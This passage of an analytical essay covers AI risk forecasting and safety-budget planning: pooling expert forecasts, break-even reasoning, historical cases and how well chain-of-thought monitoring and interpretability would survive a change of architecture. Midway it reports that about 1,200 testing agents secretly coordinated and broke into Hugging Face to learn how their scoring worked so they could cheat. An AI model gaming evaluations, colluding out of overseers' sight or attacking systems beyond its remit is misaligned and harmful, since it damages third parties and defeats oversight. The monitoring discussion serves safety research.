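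The plain average makes sense if one expert has the right picture of AI and the planner cannot tell which. In that case, it is the same as the flawed-argument formula with equal weights. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts interpret the same sort of evidence with some error, and the errors are as likely to multiply the odds by a given factor as to divide them by it. It also gives a nearly certain expert far more influence than the plain average does.

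| Forecasts | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 60% | 31% | 15% |
| 0.02% and 60% | 30% | 1.7% |
| 0% and 60% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.12% and 20% | 10% | 1.7% |

The third row shows that if Ken Archer, who gives AGI a probability of zero, joined the panel, nobody else's forecast would count. The fourth row shows a real disagreement among 22 people, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The two ways of pooling those numbers give results that differ by a factor of six.

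The plain average seems the better default for the dispute over architectures, because the two camps disagree mainly about which picture of AI is right. The median is common on larger panels, and it stops a few extreme answers from dominating. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) uses it to combine forecasts from four AI models. Their probabilities of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%.

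None of these methods accounts for whether the experts have separate evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 20%, and each then sees something that raises their estimate to 40%. If they saw the same evidence, the combined estimate should be 40%. If they saw independent pieces of evidence, the planner should apply both updates. Going from 20% to 40% multiplies the odds by 2.67, and doing that twice gives 64%. Every method in the table gives 40% in both cases.

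For large panels the more common mistake is to think that numbers bring certainty. If the errors of *n* equally good experts have a correlation of *r* with one another, averaging them is only as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two.

AI experts can make the same errors for many reasons. Engineers at one laboratory see the same internal results and may own shares in the same company. Academics who doubt LLMs may be relying on the same few papers. AI models used as forecasters are trained on much of the same text. A shared incentive biases everyone who has it in the same direction, so adding more of them to the panel does not cancel out the bias.

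A rough remedy is to average within each group before averaging across groups. If nine employees of one company say 60% and an outsider says 2%, the plain average of all ten is 54%, but counting the company as one forecast gives 31%. This gives the employees too little weight if they have separate evidence, so the planner should ask what each forecast is based on.

Discussion lets experts correct each other's mistakes, but it also makes their answers less independent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) used the Delphi method with 272 experts. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts rate each risk anonymously, see their peers' reasoning, and revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform, but agreement after three rounds is still weaker evidence than the same agreement at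 the start, because the experts have seen each other's reasoning.

### How well forecasters have predicted AI

A planner could give more weight to a group of forecasters with a much better record, but the best-known early study seemed to rule that out. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. Both groups most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

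The comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column used to separate experts from non-experts actually recorded how each person reached a prediction. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When people were sorted correctly, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside AI and futurism. The groups differ, but that doesn't show which is more accurate.

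Forecasts about benchmarks are more useful because they resolve quickly. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group paid forecasters to predict scores for June 2022. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and the result was 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on a broad set of exam questions, but overestimated progress on making image classifiers hard to fool. The MATH result came out on the day the forecasts resolved. A day earlier the record was about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked too optimistic, so a single breakthrough can change whether a forecast looks too high or too low.

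A year later, Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, ranked the public forecasting site Metaculus and himself first, followed by AI experts and then superforecasters, who are people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a larger tournament, covering 38 questions that 169 experts and superforecasters answered in 2022. Experts again did better on four AI benchmarks, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. Superforecasters also gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's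 forecasts improved accuracy a lot but still did not clearly beat that rule.

The newest comparison of forecasts with outcomes is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve an open problem of Millennium Prize calibre until about 2054. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Todd chose which forecasts to score and is among the people scored, but the forecasts are specific and most of the misses are large.

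Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered a survey from the newsletter AI Digest. Most were early in their careers and expected human-level AI soon. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on a coding benchmark, underestimated it on a cybersecurity one, and expected AI companies to earn about half the revenue they did. But they were predicting only a year ahead, which is much easier than predicting 2050.

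This evidence is a good reason to raise superforecasters' estimates of AI abilities, unless they have already adjusted them, but it is a poor basis for choosing between a 2% and a 60% chance of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the people who did best on short-run questions had no consistent view of long-run risk. In the AI Digest survey that Epoch analysed, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts of AGI to learn from. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, adds that people who predicted AI's abilities well have done worse at predicting politics and culture, which partly determine how much harm an ability causes.

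### A range or a single number

Because the inputs are so uncertain, a planner might prefer a range to the single figure of 8.8%, which would suggest too much precision. In the first example, if the 1% varies between 0.5% and 2%, the chance that the argument is sound between 60% and 95%, and the 40% between 20% and 60%, the total ranges from 1.5% to 25%.

Some philosophers also argue for using ranges, an approach usually called imprecise probability. Someone might assign 50% both to heads on a coin that has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses and to a claim they know nothing about, even though they have far more evidence about the coin. Ranges can show this difference, with 49–51% for the coin and a much wider range for the claim. Defenders of single numbers reply that the difference lies in how much new evidence should change each estimate, and that a person can keep track of this while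 still using 50% for both.

Their stronger reply is that any choice implies a probability. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 million and would prevent $200 million of harm if the dangerous ability arrives and none otherwise. Judged by expected cost, it is worth buying if the probability is above 5%. A planner who says "somewhere between 1.5% and 25%" still either buys it or doesn't, and so acts as if the probability were above or below 5%.

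This is right about the choice, but it shows less about the planner's beliefs than it seems to. Buying the measure implies only a probability somewhere above 5%. The planner may also have bought it out of caution, or because a regulator insisted, without thinking the ability likely. Implied probabilities can still reveal inconsistencies. If one department buys protection that is worth its price only when the probability is above 20%, while another refuses protection against the same event that is worth its price at 2%, no single probability justifies both decisions. The organisation could get more protection for the same money by moving some of it from the first measure to the second.

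A range is most useful when the planner compares it with the probability at which a decision would change. If the range were 6% to 25%, everyone whose estimate fell within it could agree to buy the $10 million measure without settling their dispute. With a range of 1.5% to 25%, they need either better evidence or a rule for acting on disputed probabilities. In this example, evidence about whether the ceiling argument is sound matters more than evidence about the argument's own estimate. Varying only the chance that the argument is sound moves the total between 3% and 17%, while varying only the argument's estimate moves the total between 8.4% and 9.6%.

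## What it costs to discount the risk too early or prepare too much

A planner who accepts a ceiling claim too soon may be unprepared when a dangerous ability arrives, while one who rejects it may spend heavily preparing for an ability that never does. People often argue that planners should prepare whatever the odds, because being unprepared is so much worse. That argument is strong for measures that are cheap and slow to build, but weak for measures that are expensive, barely work or are hard to undo.

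### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability of some harm, *L* the loss it would cause, *C* the cost of preparing, and *r* the share of the loss that preparing would avert. A planner who does nothing expects to lose *pL*. A planner who prepares pays *C* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Preparing is cheaper on average if

*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

With *C* = 1, *L* = 100 and *r* = 0.2, preparing costs 1 and reduces the loss by 20 if the harm occurs, so it is worthwhile if the harm is more than 5% likely.

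Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* applies the simplest cost-loss model, in which a response averts the whole loss, to Aesop's fable. Six villagers give up an hour's work, worth $60 in total, to save three sheep worth $600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely. Even if he follows this rule perfectly, up to nine in ten of his alarms could be false, so a run of false alarms does not prove that the warnings were a mistake.

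The table gives the break-even probability for a measure that costs 1.

| Share of the loss averted | Loss of 10 | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2% | Never worth it | 50% | 5% |

People argue much more about *p*, the probability of the loss, than about *r*, the share of it that preparation would avert. But *r* matters just as much, and for AI it depends partly on the architecture. A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought might avert 20% of the loss if current architectures continue, but none of it if their replacement produces no readable text. If these two cases are equally likely and equally dangerous, *r* is 10%, and the break-even probability for a loss of 100 doubles to 10%.

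Two planners who agree on a probability of 5% may still disagree about the size of the loss. With *r* at 20%, a planner who expects a loss of 10 should reject the measure, and one who expects a loss of 1,000 should adopt it. No discovery about transformers would settle that disagreement. The rule compares only averages, so an organisation that could not survive the loss has reason to prepare at a lower probability than the rule requires, just as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

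### A ceiling on ability is not a ceiling on harm

The *p* in the rule is the probability of harm, and it is easy to put in the probability of AGI instead. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in time to matter, serious harm has a 40% chance if it does, and a 10% chance if it does not. The total is

0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 11.5%.

A perfect proof that AGI is impossible would lower this only to 10%.

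A break-in in July 2026 shows how much harm AI can do without AGI. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software, and intended each agent to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

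Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers moved through several of the company's internal computer clusters over a weekend and obtained some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no sign that they had altered any public models. OpenAI later found that its agents had breached four other services, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis that's costing OpenAI millions* (2026).

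The agents' limitations did not prevent the attack, and one of their mistakes helped cause it. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. They quickly found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up a check on how answers were obtained, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. The attack also did not require every agent to be reliable, because hundreds were working on the problem and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

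The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable. According to Greenblatt's summary, the extent of the break-in was outside their scope. The exact counts may therefore be wrong, but Hugging Face's own logs of more than 17,000 events show that the attack took place.

A ceiling on LLMs' ability would still make some harms less likely. The forum essay *These are my reasons to worry less about loss of control* argues that LLM agents will level off at about the ability of a smart human. If so, they could not invent the new science that some AI takeover scenarios depend on. That is a fair reason to worry less about a takeover by LLMs, though the essay's author still wants more regulation and now worries mostly about whatever comes after LLMs. The argument doesn't make break-ins and fraud less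 worrying, since people of ordinary ability already commit them.

### When the possible loss is enormous

If *L* includes human extinction, almost any measure seems to pass the test. For example, if *C* = 1, *r* = 0.2 and *L* = 10 million, the break-even probability is one in two million, and few people can be confident that the harm is less likely than that.

But if the measure averts only one ten-millionth of that loss, the break-even probability is 100%. Nobody has measured how much most AI safety work reduces the risk of extinction, so a planner who treats *r* as known and lets *L* grow has assumed the answer. A laboratory or government with a fixed budget also has to choose between measures, and an argument that justifies all of them doesn't help it choose.

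Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes a more careful case for spending. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time, and that spending can remove at most half of this risk, with a full year's GDP removing a quarter of it. On these assumptions, and with no weight given to future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

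In the same model, it is best to spend nothing at all if, roughly,

*ξTW* < 1.

Here *ξ* is the share of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years, and *W* is the value of the lives at stake in the avoidable risk, measured in years of GDP. The main example gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6, and the best budget would fall from 15.8% of GDP to zero. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33.1% of the runs.

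The 15.8% deserves little weight, because no one has evidence that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, or any other share. The zeros are more informative because they show that the right budget can be nothing, even with everyone's life at stake, if the available measures do not work well enough. That is a strong reason to find out early which measures do.

### What a planner loses by waiting

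A planner who discounts the risk now and turns out to be wrong can spend more later, but the extra money won't recover lost lead time, the time between deciding on a safety measure and having it work. Sarma and colleagues point out that stopping and restarting is expensive because research programmes take years to mature and a supply of specialists needs sustained support.

Suppose a safety team costs $10 million a year and would avert 20% of a $1 billion loss. The team is worth funding in any year when the chance of that loss exceeds 5%. A laboratory that expects a 3% risk in each of the next two years and 10% a year after that might close the team for two years, saving $20 million and giving up protection worth $12 million. But if a new team takes three years to become useful, the laboratory would also lose protection worth another $60 million in years three, four and five. To have a new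 team ready for year three, it would have to start building one a year before closing the old one.

Some decisions can't be reversed. For example, a company that publishes a model's parameters cannot recall the copies. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that delaying adoption of a transformative technology can be best if its harms are irreversible.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, did lasting damage while governments waited. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses grew, and by 1987 world production of the two main CFCs was back to about its 1974 level.

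The science seemed to become more reassuring in the meantime. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980. Then, in May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. The models had left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds. DuPont resumed its research in 1986, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 1999.

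People rightly cite the treaty as a success because governments signed it before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone loss, but it came 13 years after the warning. One of the main CFCs lasts about a century in the air, so around 60% of what escaped in 1980 is still there, and scientists do not expect Antarctic ozone to recover until about 2066. Before the treaty, DuPont had also gone about six years with little research on substitutes.

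### Option value

Planners can sometimes spend a little now to keep the option of preparing fully later. The value of keeping that choice open until better information arrives is called option value. Suppose a $100 million programme would avert half of a $1 billion loss that is 15% likely. Its expected benefit is $75 million, so it isn't worth buying. Now suppose a test in a year will show whether the real probability is 60% or zero, and there is a one-in-four chance that it is 60%. If it is, the programme will be worth $300 million, which is $200 million more than it costs. Being able to start it then is therefore worth a quarter of $200 million, or $50 million. If that requires spending $5 million now, perhaps to train staff and reserve a site, the expected net gain is $45 million.

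The option is worthless if the planner would learn nothing new from the test or if a programme started in a year would come too late. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) examines the same choice for users of weather forecasts, weighing the benefit of deciding early against the likely improvement in the next forecast.

The American response to swine flu in 1976 went wrong partly because officials gave up an option they could have kept. Early that year, a swine flu virus infected about 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey. The illness was mild apart from one or two deaths, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, but scientists thought the virus descended from the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. In March, David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control, proposed vaccinating nearly the whole population and gave the government two weeks to decide.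 President Ford agreed, and Congress provided $135 million.

By December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and there was still no sign that swine flu was spreading. But doctors had found an excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome among vaccinated people, and the government stopped the programme. The syndrome is a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and between 3% and 10% of people with it die. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites an estimate of about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, or more than 400 in all.

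The government later asked Neustadt and Fineberg to work out what had gone wrong. In the "Reflections" chapter of *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they argue that Sencer had combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it. Manufacturers had to buy eggs at once to grow the vaccine, but nobody had to decide in March whether to inject it. The government could have stored the vaccine and started vaccinating if a second outbreak occurred. Officials who had doubted the programme told Neustadt and Fineberg that two months would have been enough to plan and carry out the vaccinations.

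Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who advised the government in 1976, defends immediate vaccination over stockpiling in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. His position has some merit, because flu can cross a country in weeks and a vaccine takes about two weeks to work. Counting only deaths, the break-even rule also supports Sencer's decision more than the programme's reputation suggests. The side effect killed at most about one person per million vaccinated, while the fairly mild pandemic of 1968 killed roughly 500 Americans per million. If the vaccine prevented 60% of such deaths, it would save 300 people per million, so vaccinating would be better than never vaccinating if the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.3%.

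But a stockpile would have saved many of the same people. If waiting for a second outbreak still saved 250 of the 300, vaccinating early would save only 50 more, and the break-even probability would rise to 2%. By autumn, after months with no cases outside Fort Dix, the actual probability may well have been below 2%. The calculation also leaves out the money, the people who survived with paralysis, and the damage to public trust.

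The official advisers had left out even more. One of them, Stallones, told Neustadt and Fineberg that the committee's reasoning amounted to a table with four boxes, in which the only bad one was a pandemic without a programme. A programme without a pandemic counted as no harm, which sets *C* to zero and makes any probability above zero enough to justify the programme.

### False alarms and credibility

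Public health authorities lost much of their credibility over the swine flu programme, and a warning is useless if nobody acts on it. Roulston and Smith include this in the break-even rule by assuming that fewer people comply when officials warn at lower probabilities. In their simplest version, half of the public complies if officials warn at 50%, and a tenth if they warn at 10%. When precautions cost very little compared with the loss, the best probability at which to warn is then about 58%, rather than close to zero as under the ordinary rule.

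That result is a weak reason for AI planners to keep quiet until they are nearly sure. The 58% figure depends on forecasts of 5%, 50% and 95% being equally common. When high forecasts are rare, as they are for extreme events, raising the warning threshold to allow for public distrust often reduces the expected cost by less than 5%. Roulston and Smith also say that the relationship between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood.

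Besides, the argument is about asking the public to act, and much preparation does not involve the public. In 1939 Szilard could rent a gram of radium without alarming anyone. Similarly, a laboratory can train incident responders in response to a 5% chance of harm and wait for stronger evidence before warning the public.

### Is it better to err on the side of caution?

Sarma and colleagues give both sides of the debate over whether underpreparing is worse than overpreparing. Large language models wrote most of the study, which the researchers directed, checked and revised. The models came from companies that AI regulation would affect, though the researchers saw no pattern of errors that favoured one side.

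The argument for caution is that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may deploy systems with dangerous abilities and no safeguards. If governments do prepare and it does not arrive until 2050, they will have built testing facilities and trained experts too early, but both will still be useful.

Preparing too much for speculative dangers leaves less money for present ones, and badly designed rules do damage of their own. Compliance costs favour large companies. A $2 million audit takes 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Rules can also discourage research and beneficial uses of AI, and nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate these harms because they are diffuse and slow to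 appear. They add that an appeal to catastrophe can justify "almost any level of precautionary spending".

Precautions against cyberattacks can hinder a victim's defence. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company had to run an open model on its own computers instead.

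Sarma and colleagues recommend measures that are useful on any timeline, and say that security policy should assume the shorter plausible timelines. This advice works well for testing facilities and expert staff, but it is less helpful for a ban or a licensing system, which may be very valuable in one scenario and harmful in another.

Governments also have to decide how much evidence a measure needs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year, 17 researchers argued that policies that commit governments heavily should require strong evidence of risk. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that too high a standard can prevent governments from getting that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are hard to measure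 or have no precedent. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries also used calls for more research to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues count the ozone debate as a similar case.

The history shows that a demand for evidence can be a pretext, but not that it is one for AI. A better argument is that the rules Casper and colleagues mainly want, which would make companies reveal more about risks, are less burdensome and easier to reverse than the heavy commitments the 17 researchers had in mind. Both sides could accept a standard of evidence that rises with the break-even probability. A small chance of harm could then justify a duty to report serious incidents, while a ban on publishing powerful models would need much stronger evidence.

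The Hugging Face investigation supports the case for a reporting duty. OpenAI chose to let the investigators in, set the scope with them and could remove any non-public information from their report. It was also preparing to go public, and Fortune expected OpenAI's handling of the incident to affect the share price. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but they admit that while drafting and editing they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators.

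## How to divide a safety budget among the possible worlds

The break-even rule applies to one measure at a time, but more measures usually pass than a laboratory with a fixed budget can pay for. Some help only if current architectures continue, and others only if something replaces those architectures.

Under a simple model, the budget should be split between the world where current architectures continue and the one where they are replaced, in proportion to how likely each world is, how much is at stake there and how much difference money makes now. A planner who thinks replacement is about twice as likely as continuation may still divide the money roughly equally if the other two factors favor continuation. Work that helps in both worlds should get most of the money only if, in each world, it is more than about half as useful as work aimed at that world alone.

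### A model with two worlds

Nobody knows whether making an advanced AI system safe would take $10 million of research or $10 billion. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) expects the chance of solving a problem whose difficulty is this uncertain to rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent. Increasing spending from $10 million to $20 million would then help about as much as increasing it from $1 billion to $2 billion.

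Let *x*ᵢ be the money spent on world *i*. The planner divides the budget to make the sum of

*w*ᵢ ln *x*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ × *S*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ,

as large as possible. Here *p* is the probability of the world, *S* is what is at stake in it, and *d* is how much each doubling of spending now would reduce the risk. An extra dollar in world *i* adds *w*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ. At the best split this must be the same in every world, since otherwise the planner could gain by moving a dollar. So each world's share of the budget equals its share of the total weight.

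Suppose a planner combines expert opinion and assigns a 30% probability to the continuation world and 70% to the replacement world, with equal stakes in each. Suppose also that spending now is twice as useful in the continuation world, because money spent later can still help in the replacement world.

| World | Probability | Stakes | Usefulness of spending now | Weight | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
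| Continuation | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 46% |
| Replacement | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 54% |

These shares are sensitive to the inputs. If continuation had a probability of 10%, its share would be 18%, and at 50% it would be 67%. The stakes may also differ between the worlds. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from the think tank Forethought, suggests that the current paradigm might be unusually safe because LLMs learn a lot about human values from human text, while a system that learned only by winning strategy games would not. If this made the replacement world 50% more dangerous, its share would rise from 54% to 64%.

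Moderate errors in the split do little harm. If the right split is 46:54, a planner who ignores timing and chooses 30:70 loses about as much as from a 6% budget cut. Putting only 1% into the continuation world would be about as bad as losing three quarters of the budget. Planners can therefore tolerate disagreement over whether that world's probability is 25% or 35%, but they should be very reluctant to round it down to zero.

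It can make sense to spend nothing on a likely world if nothing anyone does there would help. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* recommends working on outcomes that people can affect, even if they occur in a minority of worlds. That is good advice as long as the planner has a reason to think the other worlds are hopeless, and isn't dismissing them because they are unpleasant to think about.

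### Work that helps in both worlds

Suppose a dollar of shared work does as much in each world as *t* dollars of work aimed at that world. At the 46:54 split, an extra specialised dollar does the same amount of good whichever world it goes to. A shared dollar does *t* times that amount for each of the two worlds, so it does more good in total if *t* is more than 1/2.

The planner should therefore specialise if *t* is below 0.5 and put the whole budget into shared work if *t* is above about 0.54. In between, the best plan is a mix. At *t* = 0.52, for example, shared work gets about 96% and work on the replacement world gets the rest. Close to the threshold, specialising and shared work are nearly equally good, even though the best plan jumps from no shared work to almost all shared work. At *t* = 0.6, switching from the specialised split to shared work is worth as much as a 20% larger budget.

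Real projects rarely help equally in both worlds. Planners can compare them by adding up each project's usefulness in the two worlds, measured as a fraction of the value of work specialised for that world. Purely specialised work scores 1. A project with full value in the continuation world and 30% in the replacement world scores 1.3, so it is the better choice. A project that is 40% as useful in each world scores only 0.8, so being useful in any scenario is not enough to recommend a project.

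The split also depends on how well safety work transfers to a new architecture, which can matter as much as how likely the transition is. If all the work aimed at the continuation world kept 30% of its value after a change of architecture, that work should get 66% of the budget instead of 46%.

### What the calculation omits

The calculation so far leaves out the world where AI reaches a lasting plateau. Suppose the 70% for replacement is really 50% for replacement and 20% for a lasting plateau. If the harms of a plateau matter a tenth as much as those of AGI, the plateau world gets less than 2% of the budget. If they matter equally, it gets 15%. Cotton-Barratt leaves out futures without AGI on the ground that current work probably matters less in them. That is reasonable for someone who cares only about human extinction, but a government also has to deal with fraud and faulty medical software.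 These harms occur in all three worlds, which strengthens the case for working on them. With three worlds, shared work that is equally useful in each needs a *t* of only one third.

The calculation also leaves out other people's spending. Suppose everyone else spends $80 million on the continuation world and $20 million on the replacement world, and a foundation has $10 million to add. The best split of the combined $110 million is about $51 million for the continuation world and $59 million for the replacement world. The continuation world already has more than that, so the foundation should put all its money into the replacement world rather than divide it in the same proportions.

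The hardest number to estimate is *d*, the reduction in risk from a doubling of spending. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Without protection, the last AI model in the example would be about 57 times as hazardous as the laboratory's promised limit allows, so safety knowledge has to halve the hazard nearly six times to meet the limit. Nobody knows how much research one halving takes. If research on an architecture that doesn't exist yet barely reduces the risk, the planner should save much of the replacement world's share, or spend it on training people, until there is something to study.

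Some safety work that assumes LLMs will remain the main architecture could also help in a world where another architecture replaces them, even if none of the techniques transferred. Researchers could use trustworthy LLMs to help design or supervise the successor.

### How much safety work would transfer

The judgements in the last column are rough. Only for chains of thought and interpretability is there much experimental evidence.

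| Kind of work | What it relies on | What would probably survive a new architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Reading chains of thought | Reasoning in text that people can follow | Little, if the successor reasons without text |
| Interpretability of transformers | Access to the network's internals and tools that fit its parts | Some tools, after adaptation |
| Capability tests | A way to set the system a task and score the result | Most of the method, though many tests would need rebuilding |
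| Information security | Computers and parameters worth protecting | Nearly everything |
| Incident reporting | People who notice harm and have somewhere to report it | Nearly everything |
| Theoretical alignment | General assumptions about goals and learning | Possibly everything, if the assumptions fit any real system |

In July, Hugging Face needed good logs and tight control of its credentials regardless of what kind of neural network was attacking it. Security would become less valuable only if a successor to current architectures were so cheap to train that nobody needed to steal it.

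**Chains of thought.** *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report, draws on interviews with 25 experts and concludes that chain of thought is currently the most informative signal for monitoring. It also identifies more than twenty ways oversight of AI could get worse. One is a switch to latent reasoning, in which a model carries out its intermediate steps in lists of numbers instead of words. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will become dominant.

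If models stop reasoning in text, some monitoring may still be possible. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared small models that reasoned in text with models that reasoned latently. The researchers added a hint to each question, such as a user's remark that the answer might be 1020, and tested whether a monitor could tell when the hint had changed the model's answer. Some models ignored hints, so the researchers first trained them to use them.

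The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the network while the network writes its answer. It worked well whether or not the model had reasoned in text. Monitors that read the text could match the probe on mathematics, where a copied answer often contradicted the written working. Ferreira and colleagues also translated the latent steps back into words. Monitors trained on these translations matched the probe on mathematics but not on common-sense questions, where many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer.

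This is encouraging, but the models had only about a billion parameters, and copying a hint is much simpler than planning sabotage. A probe also requires access to the network's internals, which a laboratory has for its own models. An outside tester who sees only the text may have just the final answer to examine.

Developers will partly decide how much of this work transfers, since they choose which architectures to build. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argues for banning chains of thought that nobody can monitor and says that laboratories already seem reluctant to give up readable reasoning. If such a ban held, monitoring chains of thought would keep more of its value, even in the replacement world.

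**Interpretability.** Most current methods for understanding a network's internals come from work on transformers that predict the next word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have adapted several of these methods to other designs, with varying success. An early example is *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which covers Mamba and RWKV, two designs that carry information forward in a compressed state instead of using ordinary self-attention. It reproduced two results from transformers. Adding a vector to a model's internal activity could steer its behavior, and simple probes could recover the right answer from a model trained to give a wrong one.

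But Mamba and RWKV models are still language models, so this is weak evidence about world models. Even a modest change in architecture can break a method. Many recent transformers send each word through a few of their "experts", small sub-networks that can number 256 or more in a layer. Barez and colleagues explain that when a researcher alters the activity in one layer to see what it does, later layers may use different experts, which makes it hard to tell what caused the change in the output.

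*Behavioral Monitoring of JEPA World Models with Jacobian Centroids* (Walker, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2026) provides some direct evidence on LeCun's alternative. It studies a small JEPA that works from pictures instead of text. A planner tries out sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted result is nearest the goal. On a block-pushing task, the system succeeded 88% of the time when the goal was 25 steps away, but only 19% at 75 steps.

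Walker and colleagues built a monitor that measures how the network's internal layers respond to their inputs. The monitor flagged 29% of the harder attempts before the system had made a move, and all the flagged attempts failed. Giving the flagged attempts a nearer goal raised the overall success rate to 26%, compared with 23% when the same number of randomly chosen attempts got nearer goals.

So a system that reasons without words is not necessarily opaque. This JEPA consists largely of transformer layers, so a new architecture may reuse parts that researchers already know how to study. But the monitor detected plans that would fail, and a safety monitor would need to detect dangerous plans that would succeed. The evidence is also limited to one family of models on two simple tasks.

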